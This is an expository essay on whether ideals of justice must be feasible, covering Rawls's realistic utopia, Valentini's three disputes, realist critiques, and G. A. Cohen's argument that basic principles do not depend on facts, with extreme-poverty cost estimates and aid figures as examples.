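# Must an ideal be achievable? Feasibility, ideal theory and the benchmark for the long-term future

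## What is the dispute over ideal and nonideal theory about?

Ideal theory is the part of political philosophy about what a fully just society would be like. Nonideal theory is about what people and governments should do when some of them act unjustly, or when conditions are too harsh for full justice. The American philosopher John Rawls introduced both terms in 1971, and philosophers have since argued about the purpose of ideal theory and how far it may depart from what people are able or willing to do. Much of that argument is about whether a standard of justice must be one that some society could meet.

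Extreme poverty, for example, affected about 800 million people in 2025, according to Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou's *End of extreme poverty* (2026). *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses household surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live, to design cash transfers that a government could run with the information it actually has. Extrapolating to the rest of the world, the study estimates that $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world output, would reduce the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day (at 2017 prices, adjusted for purchasing power) to 1%. If a rule split this cost in proportion to income, each person's fair share would be about 0.28% of their income, or roughly one day's income a year, which almost everyone outside poverty could afford.

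Almost nobody will pay it, though, judging by what governments give. The UN General Assembly agreed in 1970 that donor countries should give 0.7% of national income in aid, according to the UK government's aid statistics. Of the 34 donors on the aid committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, four exceeded that figure in 2025: Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden (OECD, 2026). The donors together gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their income. This was 23.1% less in real terms than the year before, the largest fall on record, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). If the donors had reached 0.7% as a group, they would have given about $295 billion more, which is nearly the whole cost of the transfers.

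Suppose a philosopher proposes the fair-share rule as a requirement of justice. People can follow it, but most will not. Some philosophers consider this a flaw in the rule, while others fault only the people who do not pay.

### Rawls's division

Rawls distinguished ideal from nonideal theory to limit his subject. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), he looks for the principles that would regulate a "well-ordered" society. In such a society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too, and the main institutions satisfy those principles and are known to do so. Rawls assumes strict compliance, meaning that everyone acts justly and does their part. He also assumes favourable circumstances, meaning roughly that the society is economically and socially developed enough to make justice achievable. Ideal theory makes both assumptions, and nonideal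 theory drops at least one.

Dropping the assumptions leaves two kinds of problem, which Rawls distinguished by whether anyone has done wrong. The first kind comes from limits set by nature or history. Children have fewer liberties than adults, for instance, and even a just state regulates liberty of conscience to keep public order. The task in these cases is to find a just way of living with the limit. The second kind arises because injustice already exists, and Rawls included punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation for past wrongs. In the poverty case, a drought that leaves a country unable to feed itself is a problem of the first kind, while wealthy people who could pay their share but refuse create a problem of the second.

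Rawls granted that the problems of injustice are "the pressing and urgent matters", but he put ideal theory first because he believed it gives "the only basis for the systematic grasp" of them. This has some force for the fair-share rule, since nobody can say that a rich person is keeping what belongs to others without some view of what she would hold under just arrangements. But Rawls says he "shall assume" that no other route leads to a deeper understanding. He also concedes that principles chosen for favourable conditions may no longer hold in worse ones. A theory could identify who is failing to comply without showing what everyone else should do next.

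For a long time, philosophers commonly used Rawls's terms but gave the distinction itself little serious critical attention, as Simmons (2010) complained in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*. When critics did examine it, they attacked "ideal theory" for several different faults, and it was not always clear that they were attacking the same thing.

### Three disputes under one name

In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, Valentini (2012) separates three contrasts that this literature had conflated: full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and end-state versus transitional theory. All three go back to Rawls, but each raises a different question about the fair-share rule.

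Philosophers in the compliance dispute take the rule as given and disagree about what a person owes when others break it. Valentini imagines Sandra, a wealthy woman in an unjust society, who gives the share that would end poverty if everybody else gave theirs. Nobody else does, so her money helps only a handful of people. She could give far more at little cost, and many would think she ought to. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform, which is his fair share. The cause is short of campaigners, but more hours from Hugh would help it little, so it is not clear that he owes any. Jason could join a protest to stop an unjust imprisonment, but it will achieve nothing unless others come, and none will. He may owe less than his share, or nothing. Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all three people. She suggests that each ought to do what is reasonably within their power,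 but what that requires depends heavily on what counts as reasonable.

The dispute between utopian and realistic theory is about whether facts about what people can or will do should shape principles of justice. At the utopian end, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen held that basic principles of justice do not rest on any facts at all. Rawls takes some facts into account, including moderate scarcity and limited altruism, in pursuit of what he later called a "realistic utopia". Political realists want to include many more, such as greed and corruption. The dispute continues in the ethics of poverty, where critics routinely call theories of global distributive equality too "ideal" or "utopian", as Valentini reports in *The Case for Ideal Theory*.

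Both approaches have a drawback, which Valentini illustrates with an example. Suppose justice requires the wealthy to give 60% of their income to the poor. A theory that demands this will probably motivate nobody. A theory that allows for selfishness might demand only 1%, which people may actually give, but they will then seem to have done all that justice requires, when by assumption they owe sixty times as much. Valentini proposes that how many facts a theory should take as given depends on the question. Someone who wants to measure how badly a society is failing should take very few as given, and someone who wants prescriptions that will work here and now should take more. Stemplowska, in *What's Ideal about Ideal Theory?*, similarly argues that philosophers should stop treating ideal and nonideal theories as rivals.

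This advice is sensible, but it does not end the disagreement. Valentini's minimal assumptions for the yardstick already include limited altruism, a fact about how much people care for strangers. If limited altruism is allowed to lower the standard, a defender of the yardstick has to explain why ordinary selfishness should not be allowed to lower it too.

The dispute between end-state and transitional theory is about whether we must identify the ideal before we can work out how to make society more just. In his later book *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls described nonideal theory as the study of how a society might reach a long-term goal, usually in gradual steps, and he thought that the goal therefore had to come first. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disagrees, arguing that people can recognise an improvement in justice without a picture of perfect justice. In the case of poverty,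 the dispute is over whether anyone needs to know what a fully just world economy would look like before concluding that the transfers would make the present one more just.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could consistently hold that the fair-share rule is correct whatever people are like, that Sandra owes more than her share while others default, and that reformers should forget about the perfect world economy and look for the next improvement. That person sides with the utopians about the standard, takes partial compliance seriously when giving advice, and agrees with Sen about method.

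Conversely, full compliance would not remove every limit on what is feasible. Even if every taxpayer paid in full and every household reported its income honestly, officials would lack the money and staff to survey every household in the world regularly, so some transfers would still go to the wrong places. The main subject here is the dispute over which limits, if any, a standard must respect. The other two disputes matter where they bear on it.

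### Four senses of "possible"

Much of the confusion in that dispute comes from the word "possible", which has at least four senses. From widest to narrowest, they are logically possible, physically possible, feasible and likely.

An outcome is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. A world in which everybody earns more than the average income is logically impossible. An outcome is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. Food parcels that travel faster than light are logically possible but physically impossible.

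An outcome is feasible if some agent or group of agents is able to bring it about. Feasibility is narrower than physical possibility, though philosophers disagree about how much narrower. For example, if officials could see exactly how far each household falls below the poverty line and pay it exactly the difference, the bill would be only 0.08% of world output. Such transfers are physically possible, but *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* describes them as not feasible. Household surveys typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, and frequent surveys of everyone would cost far too much. If payments depended on the answers, households would also have a reason to misreport them. The higher figure of 0.28% is the cost of a policy that uses information that is cheaper to collect, such as the materials of a house.

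Even that policy is feasible only in a particular sense. The researchers say their results show what is technically feasible, and that political requirements might change the costs. They had already left out some information, including household income because it is hard to verify and ethnicity because it is likely to cause controversy. So "feasible" may mean that an administration could carry out the policy if it had the money, or that a government could also win support for it. When people dispute whether the fair-share rule is feasible, critics usually have the political sense in mind and defenders the technical one.

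"Likely" is narrower still. Four countries gave more than 0.7% of their income in aid in 2025, which is fair evidence that other rich countries can do so, but no evidence that they will. *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move*, by campaigners in the DAC-CSO Reference Group, reports that the OECD expects aid to fall by a further 5.8% in 2026. An outcome may be unlikely because people would try and fail, or because they would never try. Only in the first case is the low probability much evidence about what they are able to do.

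A theory of justice is concerned with outcomes that depend on what people choose to do, and any such outcome that is likely is also feasible. Each step down the list leaves fewer of these outcomes, and the best one left is never better than the best at the step above. The ordering does not always hold for other events, such as next year's earthquakes, which may be likely even though no agent could bring them about.

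### Targets, benchmarks and two kinds of standard

An ideal can serve as a target to move towards or as a benchmark for measuring how far things fall short. Rawls used his ideal in both ways. He wrote that it sets up "an aim to guide the course of social reform", and that existing institutions are unjust to the extent that they depart from it without sufficient reason. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026), a survey of the debate, treats whether ideal theory provides a target and whether it provides a benchmark as separate questions, and the poverty research shows why they are separate. The UN's goal of eradicating extreme poverty by 2030 is a target. The all-seeing transfer scheme would make a poor target because nobody can carry it out, but it works well as a benchmark. The researchers compare their own policy with it to measure the cost of imperfect information. In the 34 countries,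 the realistic policy costs 4.0 times as much for the same reduction in the poverty gap, the total amount by which poor households fall below the line.

A benchmark also needs a scale for measuring how far short of it we fall. Rawls proposed judging injustice by its distance from the ideal, but he called this idea "extremely rough" and left the measurement largely to intuition, helped by a ranking of which principles are most urgent.

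A standard of justice covers only part of what makes a society good. In Rawls's account, it concerns how institutions assign rights and duties and divide the benefits of cooperation. A society can also have other virtues, such as being efficient or liberal, and Rawls called a conception that covers all the virtues and gives each a weight a social ideal. Cohen likewise took justice to be one value among several. Two societies might satisfy the fair-share rule equally well, yet one might be better overall because its people live longer and happier lives. So the most just society available need not be the best one.

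What a percentage means depends on these distinctions. The aid that donors gave in 2025 was 37% of the UN's target, but the same sum was 25% of what they would have given at Norway's rate of 1.03%. Claims about the long-term future also depend on the choice of denominator. Suppose someone says a future would realise "10% of what was possible". If the ceiling is the best future that the laws of physics permit, people may have done everything in their power. If the ceiling is the best future that anyone could have brought about, people could have achieved ten times as much value. The speaker also has to say whether the 10% measures justice or overall good. The figure alone does not show that anyone should aim for the ceiling, which serves only as a benchmark.

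## Which limits does Rawls's realistic utopia accept?

Rawls's "realistic utopia" is the best society possible given people's moral psychology, but with laws as they might be rather than as they are. It is much more modest than the laws of physics would allow, though well beyond what people will probably do. The two facts that limit it most are that people cannot be relied on to keep to principles that are too demanding, and that free people will never all agree about religion or how to live. Cohen objected that Rawls took too many facts into account, while political realists complain that he took too few.

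### What Rawls took from Rousseau

Rousseau opens *The Social Contract* by proposing to take "men as they are and laws as they might be", and Rawls adopts the formula in *The Law of Peoples*. By "men as they are" he means people's moral and psychological nature, and how that nature works within a framework of institutions. By "laws as they might be" he means laws as they ought to be. Rawls wants to know how people with this nature would act if they had grown up in a just world, which their present behaviour may not show. A rich man who refuses to pay his fair share towards ending poverty, for example, grew up in an unjust world and might have acted differently had he grown up in a just one.

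Rawls sets seven conditions for a liberal society to count as a realistic utopia, and two of them make its conception of justice realistic. The conception must rely on the actual laws of nature and achieve the kind of stability they allow. It must also be workable and applicable to existing institutions. Rawls's example of a workable idea is "primary goods", which citizens need whatever their plans: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Anyone can observe roughly what share of these a citizen has. Sen would instead compare what people are able to do and be. Rawls granted that this matters more to their lives, but he thought a government applying Sen's idea directly would need more information than it could collect.

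Rawls calls a conception of justice utopian if it uses moral ideals and principles to specify a just society. He has in mind liberal conceptions that list basic rights and liberties, give them priority over the general good, and assure everyone enough primary goods to use their freedoms.

His other four conditions concern how people who disagree can live together. The conception must draw its essential elements from political ideas, such as the idea of a free citizen, without relying on any one religion or philosophy of life. Institutions must lead people to develop a sense of justice as they grow up. Social unity must rest on a political conception that people of different faiths can affirm. The conception should also contain its own case for toleration, though Rawls allows that a society could do without one if all its religions and philosophies already taught toleration.

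None of the seven conditions is about probability. Rawls writes that the aim of his theory would be fully achieved when every society had a liberal or at least a decent regime, "however unlikely that may be". He believed, following Kant, that a society of such peoples would come about, but his argument requires only that it be possible.

Some people regard even Rawls's realistic utopia as a fantasy after the Holocaust. Rawls accepted that something like the Holocaust could happen again, but replied that if we let great evils destroy our hope, the people who committed them will have won. This is a reason to want the hope to be well founded, but for evidence that it is, Rawls has to rely on his account of human nature.

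### Human nature as a limit

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. Suppose they compare two arrangements. The first gives nine people in ten a life worth 100 and the tenth a life worth 10, for an average of 91. The second gives the nine 80 and the tenth 60, for an average of 78. Someone who cares only about the average would pick the first, and so would someone willing to gamble on being among the nine.

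Rawls thinks the choosers could not agree to it in good faith. The agreement is permanent, so whoever ends up with 10 must live with it for life and keep supporting the institutions responsible, for the sake of people who already have more. Rawls calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the "strains of commitment". People can rationally take a gamble while planning to escape the result if they lose, but they cannot sincerely agree to something they expect to be unable to honour. Rawls concludes that people can agree to fewer things than they can rationally choose. He argues that they would choose two principles, one guaranteeing equal basic liberties and the other, roughly, permitting inequalities only when they benefit the worst off.

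Rawls says that agreements like the first arrangement "exceed the capacity of human nature". This objection counts against a principle only when people could live more easily with another one. If every available principle carried similar risks, Rawls adds, the choosers would have to ignore the problem. He also does not count every hardship equally. He concedes that people who benefit from clearly unjust institutions may find change hard to accept, but he does not treat this as an objection to the change.

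The strains of commitment concern whether people could keep to a principle, but Rawls also considers whether living under it would make them want to. He calls a conception of justice stable when it generates its own support. He thinks this happens when institutions satisfy the principles for a long period and everyone knows that they do. Each citizen then sees that these institutions protect her liberties and work to her benefit. Rawls treats it as a psychological law that people tend to love and support whatever affirms their own good, so he expects her to grow attached to the institutions and want to do her part in them.

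Later in the book, Rawls traces this attachment back to childhood. Children who see that their parents love them come to love their parents in return. As they grow up and join fair cooperative groups, they learn to trust other members who do their share. Eventually they see that just institutions benefit them and the people they care about, and they acquire a sense of justice. At each stage, people respond in kind to how others treat them.

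According to Rawls, a society that publicly aimed at the highest average well-being would have less of this support. It could ask the worst off to accept lower prospects for their whole lives so that others could gain. They would do so willingly only if they identified strongly with other people's interests. A utilitarian could answer that instability and lost self-respect lower the average, so maximizing the average already takes them into account. Rawls replies that the principle of utility has to be the one that society publicly accepts. If a society that publicly followed his two principles would have higher average well-being, utilitarians have a reason to choose his principles over their own.

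Rawls wants a just society to have "stability for the right reasons", in which people act from a sense of justice that they acquired by growing up under just institutions. Two churches that tolerate each other only because neither could win a war do not meet this standard, even if their truce lasts a century. Rawls calls such a truce a *modus vivendi*, and it could end as soon as one church grew stronger. The requirement rules out principles that people would still resent after a lifetime under them, but it does not rule out principles merely because people reject them today.

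### Why free people go on disagreeing

*A Theory of Justice* described a well-ordered society whose members held fairly similar basic moral beliefs. Rawls later decided that free people would come to hold conflicting "comprehensive doctrines", his name for religious, philosophical and moral outlooks that cover much of life. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) calls this diversity the normal result of free institutions.

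Rawls calls this disagreement "reasonable pluralism" because many of the people who disagree are reasonable. Reasonable people, in his sense, are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation and to honour them, even when this somewhat disadvantages them, if others do the same. Their disagreements come from what he calls the "burdens of judgment", which *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* describes as factors that lead people to incompatible views even when they use their moral powers diligently.

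Two conscientious doctors might disagree about whether a dying patient may ask for help to end her life. The evidence about pressure on vulnerable patients is complex and conflicting. Both doctors care about mercy and about protecting life, but they weigh them differently. "Unbearable suffering" is a vague phrase, and some cases are hard to classify. One doctor has spent thirty years in a hospice and the other in a psychiatric ward, which affects how each reads the evidence. All these factors are on Rawls's list, and none involves stupidity or self-interest. More discussion might bring the two doctors closer, but there is no reason to expect it to bring a whole society to one view.

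A government could produce more agreement by force. Rawls gives the example of Christian authorities, who persecuted heresy for centuries with the help of state power. He concludes that a society could stay united around one comprehensive doctrine only if the state used its power oppressively. This would be true even of a humane secular philosophy, since people free to question it would start to leave it.

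The alternative is an "overlapping consensus", which Rawls describes in *Justice As Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* as including all the opposing doctrines likely to last and gain followers in a more or less just democracy. Each group supports the same political conception for its own reasons. For example, a Catholic might defend religious liberty because she believes God gave every person dignity, while a follower of Kant might defend it because he values autonomy.

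*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* breaks the reasoning into steps. For every reasonable comprehensive view, some free and equal citizen holds another reasonable view that cannot be reconciled with it. A legitimate constitution therefore cannot require people to endorse any of these views. But there is a political conception that conflicts with no reasonable view, and a constitution can rest on it. The last step is the most open to doubt, because it asserts that such a conception exists.

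Rawls makes a consensus easier to find by restricting who has to agree. He counts a doctrine as reasonable only if it accepts constitutional democracy, so some of the consensus follows from the definition. *Public Reason*, a Pomona College course handout, questions whether the burdens of judgment lead to toleration, since some believers may recognise that those who disagree with them are reasonable and still refuse to tolerate error when souls are at stake. Rawls says that political liberalism does not engage with people who want to impose the whole truth through politics. His theory can explain why others may resist these people, but it cannot show that there will be few enough of them for a society to be stable.

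### What the realists think he left out

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people disagree about justice for the same reasons that they disagree about religion. Evidence about taxation is as complex as evidence about assisted dying, and voters weigh liberty and equality differently. Yet in the well-ordered society that Rawls (2001) describes in *Justice as Fairness*, everyone accepts "the very same political conception of justice". Waldron sees no reason why free people should be able to agree about justice if their freedom makes agreement about the good life unattainable.

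Rawls's best reply is to ask for less agreement. In a 1998 letter about revising *Political Liberalism*, he says many readers had misunderstood the book. Its subject was a family of reasonable liberal conceptions, and his own theory was only one of them. Citizens may disagree about which conception is best, provided they accept the others as reasonable, "even if barely so", as he writes in *The Law of Peoples*. They can then settle particular disputes by voting.

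This answers much of Waldron's objection but makes the ideal less precise. If several conceptions qualify, a society can fall far short of one and come close to another, so there is no single distance from justice to measure. People will also dispute which conceptions belong in the family. Libertarians, for instance, may accept the list of basic liberties but deny that the state must assure everyone the means to use them.

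Klosko, in *An Empirical Approach to Political Liberalism*, thinks that philosophers should use social science to find out what citizens believe and develop principles with that evidence in view. Rawls starts from ideas he finds in the public culture of democracies, such as that citizens are free and equal. He could reply that a survey records the beliefs of people raised under imperfect institutions, whereas his theory concerns people raised under better ones. That is fair, but it makes his prediction of consensus very hard to test.

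The political theorist William Galston doubts Rawls's moral psychology. He argues that people vary in their capacity for justice, so some will remain unmoved by it however well their society brings them up. Rawls can accept much of this. He requires only that citizens act justly "for the most part", and *The Law of Peoples* allows many of them to lapse on occasion so long as enough others behave well. He also grants that even a well-ordered society would need some coercion.

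Galston's point is a more serious problem for Rawls if the unjust minority is large or visible, and Rawls gives no estimate of its size. If 5% of taxpayers cheat, the rest may hardly notice, and inspectors can catch some of the cheats. If 40% cheat, honest taxpayers may feel like fools and stop paying too. In Rawls's own account, people develop a sense of justice by responding in kind, so they are likely to respond in kind to cheating as well as to fairness.

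Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss object to the question that Rawls starts from. Williams held that the first task of politics is to secure order and safety, and that a state is legitimate if it does so in a way that makes sense to the people under its power. He objected to treating politics as the application of a moral theory worked out beforehand. He wrote that when a government decides a dispute, the losers learn only that they have lost, not whether they were wrong. Geuss wanted political philosophers to begin with who holds power, what they do with it and who benefits. He thought that a theory of ideal justice could distract people from these questions and so help those in charge.

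Rawls was more alert to both worries than these criticisms suggest. He traced liberalism to the breakdown of order in the European wars of religion, and he counted settling such conflicts among the tasks of philosophy. He also warned that political philosophy can be used corruptly to defend an unjust status quo, and said that people should check his own theory for this from time to time. In a note on the historian E. H. Carr in *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls replied to those who would start from power. Carr, who had criticised utopian thinking about international relations, treated reasonable political opinion as a compromise between power and morality. Rawls answered that unless moral principles limit how people may use power, the powerful will settle the terms of the compromise.

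This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to do without moral standards altogether, but a weaker one to Williams, who did not want that. He could agree that power needs limits and still deny that Rawls's principles supply them in a society where few people find those principles convincing.

Cozzaglio and Favara (2022) try to turn these realist ideas into an account of feasibility with three requirements for a political standard. It must be politically intelligible, meaning that it fits the nature of politics, which they take to include permanent conflict. The people subject to it must be able to recognise it as authoritative, given their own beliefs and history. It must also be contestable, meaning that its supporters present it as open to criticism and revision. A standard that depends on ending conflict by consensus fails, but a demand for radical change can pass, however far it is from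 the present.

This use of "feasible" is unusual because it concerns whether a standard is suitable for politics, not whether anyone could meet it. A suitable standard might describe a society that nobody has the means to create.

Rawls could claim to meet most of their requirements. An overlapping consensus leaves religious and moral conflict in place, and the family of liberal conceptions of justice leaves citizens much to contest in elections. He also builds his principles from ideas already familiar in democratic societies. The main disagreement is about basic liberties, which Rawls wanted to protect from ordinary political bargaining. He could allow philosophers and citizens to question the case for religious freedom while refusing to let a majority trade that freedom away.

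If the beliefs of everyone subject to a standard count equally, the requirement of recognition might rule out abolition in a slave society, where masters may find the demand senseless and some slaves may have learned to accept their place. Williams saw this danger and argued that acceptance of a regime does not justify it if the regime's own coercive power produced that acceptance. But to apply this qualification, realists must separate the beliefs that power has produced from those that people would hold anyway. Rawls faces much the same task with his facts about human nature.

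### Permanent facts and products of institutions

Rawls expects just institutions to change some facts about people but not others. He thinks most people under such institutions would come to cooperate willingly on fair terms. They would still disagree about religion and still find it hard to care about everyone's interests as much as their own.

Rawls offers no method for telling the two kinds of fact apart. He says that the limits of the possible "are not given by the actual", because people can change their institutions and much else. He calls the problem of finding those limits a deep question but does not pursue it. In *The Law of Peoples* he says we have to rely on conjecture and speculation.

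In practice Rawls relies on history, which supports him fairly well on religion. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council committed the Catholic Church to religious freedom for everyone. An observer in 1600 might reasonably have concluded that Catholics would never accept it. The Church had punished heresy for centuries, and many Protestants also persecuted people they considered heretics. Religious disagreement survived as toleration spread. If this happened under free institutions, it is reasonable to treat intolerance as more changeable than disagreement.

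Rawls has much less evidence about how far people can come to identify with one another's interests. No children have grown up under institutions that everyone knew to be committed to the highest average well-being, or in the well-ordered society Rawls describes, so nobody has seen what motives either would produce. He is optimistic about how his own institutions would affect people's motives and pessimistic about utilitarian ones. His law that people support whatever affirms their own good gives him some reason for the difference. But he drew that law from people raised under past and present institutions, and a utilitarian can ask why it should hold under others.

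Rawls calls reasonable pluralism permanent because it lasts as long as people are free, and he treats their freedom as settled because justice requires it. Unlike ageing, pluralism could shrink under a sufficiently brutal government, at least for a time. This limit on his utopia therefore rests partly on a moral judgement. Someone who valued religious unity more than liberty could agree with all of Rawls's claims about history and psychology and still deny that every ideal has to accept disagreement.

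## Do basic principles of justice depend on facts?

Cohen (2003), in *Facts and principles*, argued that no basic principle of justice rests on a fact, whether about human nature or about what is feasible. Rawls thought the opposite. He lets the people behind his veil of ignorance know general facts about human psychology and social institutions, because he thinks they could not choose any principles without these facts. If Cohen is right, the limits Rawls accepted matter only when people apply justice to a particular world and are not part of its foundations.

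### The argument

By a principle, Cohen means a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. By a fact, he means any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out these definitions and the premises of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A fact supports a principle only because of some further principle, which explains why the fact matters.
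2. The further principle does not rest on that fact. Someone who stopped believing the fact could go on holding the principle.
3. The further principle may rest on a different fact, in which case there is another principle behind it. But this chain comes to an end.
4. The principle at the end of the chain therefore rests on no fact.

Cohen's own example is about promises. Suppose Anna thinks people should keep their promises because people can pursue their projects safely only when others keep theirs. A builder cannot start on a house if her suppliers may not deliver. This fact supports keeping promises only if we should help people pursue their projects, so Anna must hold that principle too. If the fact turned out to be false, perhaps because everyone could insure cheaply against disappointment, Anna would lose her reason for keeping promises. She could still think we should help people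 with their projects.

Anna might hold that principle because of another fact, that people can be happy only if they can pursue projects of their own. This fact supports the principle only if we should promote happiness. If people without projects were just as happy, Anna could stop caring about projects and still care about happiness. If someone asks her why we should promote happiness, she may have no further fact to offer, in which case the chain ends there. Cohen does not claim that this is the right account of promising, and another person's chain might end in a different principle.

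Cohen gives two reasons why the chain must end. Few people believe that there are infinitely many principles, each resting on another. And if the chain never ended, Anna would not know why she holds the principles she does. But Cohen also applies his conclusion to "the objective truth about principles" (quoted in Bertram 2003, *Cohen on facts and principles*). The truth about morality need not be short enough for Anna to grasp, so only his first reason applies here. Ypi, in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man*, thinks that an infinite regress does threaten principles like Cohen's, as it threatened Plato's theory of forms.

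Some readers compare Cohen to the tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue. The tortoise will not accept a conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as a premise, and then demands another rule, and so on without end. Cohen replies that he is asking why a fact supports a principle, not demanding a missing premise, and that nobody can ask this about a principle that rests on no fact.

Mandle objects that justification can run in both directions. People may reject slavery because they believe in equality, and also grow surer of equality because they are certain that slavery is wrong. The philosopher Tom Hurka replies with a comparison to physics. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we learn about gravity by watching things fall. Similarly, our judgements about slavery could be evidence for a basic principle without making it true. This reply protects Cohen's argument if moral principles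 have explanations as falling balls do, which many followers of Rawls would question.

### Justice and rules of regulation

Cohen thought Rawls had mistaken rules of regulation for principles of justice. A rule of regulation is an instrument, such as a tax law or a social norm, that a society adopts for its likely effects. People choosing one need to know the facts, and they should care about values besides justice. They may want a rule to be stable, for example, or want everyone to be able to see whether others are following it. According to Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, Cohen allowed that Rawls's veil of ignorance, or something like it, might be a good way to choose rules of regulation. He denied that it could show what justice is.

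The poverty transfers discussed earlier illustrate this distinction. A government that pays households according to the materials of their houses will miss some poor families who have good roofs. If it cannot afford to check everyone's income, this may still be the best rule available. On Cohen's view, even the best available rule can leave those families with less than justice requires.

In a passage that Valentini quotes, Cohen uses a model from economics to describe the choice of rules. Suppose that justice and prosperity are the only values, that we score each from 0 to 10, and that we multiply the scores to get a society's overall value. A society with 8 for justice and 3 for prosperity is then worth 24, and so is one with 3 for justice and 8 for prosperity. Both lie on the same "indifference curve", which joins equally good combinations. In Cohen's model, the curves do not depend on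 facts, because they express only how much each value matters. The facts determine the "feasible set", the combinations that a society can reach.

If a society can reach either of those combinations or 6 for each value, it should choose 6 for each, which is worth 36. Suppose officials then discover a cheap way to verify incomes, which makes 8 for justice and 6 for prosperity possible. This is worth 48, so they should change the rules. The discovery does not change the curves or the standard of justice behind the scores.

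Justice may also favour something that few people would choose overall. Cohen imagines a group who share manna from heaven equally. One day an extra piece falls on Jane's plot. She cannot move it, but she can destroy it, and she does so because she thinks it unfair to have more than the others for no good reason. Keeping the manna would have made her better off and nobody worse off. Cohen accepts this as a reason for keeping it, but not as a reason of justice, and he calls Jane "a remarkably just person".

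Mandle suspects that Jane is showing solidarity, which is a different virtue from justice. He changes the case so that everyone lives in complete isolation and Jane somehow learns that she has received more. He argues that destroying the food would then be foolish, because justice gives people reasons only if they can at least interact. But Cohen could agree that Jane should eat the manna and still think it unfair that she has more. The example persuades only people who already think that a distribution can be unfair when nobody can do anything useful about it.

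### Moving "can" inside the principle

"Ought implies can" looks like a counterexample to Cohen's argument. If people don't have to do what they can't, then what they ought to do seems to depend on a fact about their abilities. Cohen answers by making the basic principle conditional. In Bertram's wording, one should do a thing if one is in a world where doing it is possible. For example, "Rich people should end extreme poverty" is false if no transfer could ever reach the poor, but "If rich people can end extreme poverty, they should" might be true whether or not they can.

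Valentini, in *On the Messy "Utopophobia vs Factophobia" Controversy*, describes a case in which the condition fails. Tim is stranded on an island with plenty of food and water, while Tom is in dire need on another. The difference is pure luck, and neither people nor goods can cross between the islands, so Tim has no duty to help. Philosophers who use "unjust" to evaluate situations can still call this one unjust, meaning that someone ought to put it right if they could. Others think injustice requires somebody to have failed in a duty, so they would call Tom's plight regrettable instead. Valentini thinks little depends on which word they use.

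The meaning of "can" matters much more. The philosopher David Estlund uses "utopophobia" for watering down moral principles because people are unlikely to follow them. Valentini coins "factophobia" for the opposite tendency, developing principles under assumptions far removed from the facts, and she attributes it to Cohen. She thinks "can" should cover whatever human beings are able to do. No state is able to eliminate crime, so no state has a duty to, even though each sane citizen is able to obey the law. But suppose a party believes that high earners ought to pay 75% tax on income above £250,000, and knows that the proposal would frighten voters and drive capital abroad. The party would be sensible to propose a lower rate, but in Valentini's view the rich still owe the 75% because they are able to pay it.

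When nobody knows whether something is possible, Valentini puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. She worries that people who give up on global justice because it might be impossible will make it harder to achieve. This is a good reason to keep studying demanding principles but a weaker reason to act on them, since a government that attempts the impossible may waste money that could have done some good.

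### Could the chain end in a rule of method?

Constructivists, including Rawls, think that principles of justice are valid because a suitable procedure would produce them. In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the chain of justification ends in something that rests on no fact, but argue that it could be a rule about how to theorize. They propose that one ought not to start from assumptions beyond what one can plausibly claim to know. Since nobody has a compelling proof that independent moral truths do or do not exist, they argue, philosophers should use a procedure that does not rely on such truths. The resulting principles of justice would rest on facts, with no deeper moral principle behind them.

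Cohen anticipated this reply, pointing out that Rawls's procedure treats people as free and equal, which is already a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that equality can come from the demands of reason alone. They imagine three people who must live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to have more, and the third believes in equality. None of them can prove the others wrong, so anyone who imposed his own view would be acting on a claim he could not support. Ronzoni and Valentini consider that irrational, and conclude that the three have to look for rules they can all accept.

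Irrationality does not seem to be the whole problem. The man who wants a hierarchy might admit that he cannot prove he is right, and impose it anyway because he wants to be at the top. His mistake, if he is making one, seems to be that he ignores what he owes the other two, and that explanation relies on a moral principle again. Ronzoni and Valentini acknowledge that they have only sketched how a rule of method could produce principles of justice.

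Their objection about metaphysics is stronger. Cohen's steps concern only how principles depend on facts, and he says the steps are neutral about whether moral truths exist. Someone who thinks that moral claims merely express attitudes could accept all four. So to show that people discover justice rather than construct it, and that justice is the same in every possible world, Cohen would have to defend a far more controversial view about moral truth.

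### Is the result empty?

Some philosophers doubt Cohen's conclusion, and others accept it but find it unimportant, according to *On the Theoretical Significance of G. A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* (2017). Kofman argues in *How Insensitive* that the conclusion can be trivial, because anyone can take a principle that rests on a fact and put the fact into an "if" clause. For example, Anna might say, "If people can pursue their projects safely only when others keep promises, then people should keep promises." She could hold this principle whether or not the fact is true, but the principle does not explain why she should care about promises.

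Cohen can reply that this is why he asks for an explanation. The principle that we should help people with their projects does explain why promises matter. Bertram also expects the principles at the end of the chain to have real content, for example that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect. In other cases there may be little left to explain. Torture is wrong partly because it causes agony. The principle behind that fact, that people should not cause agony, adds almost nothing for someone who knows what agony is like. Kofman's complaint is therefore fair about cases like torture, but much less fair about promises.

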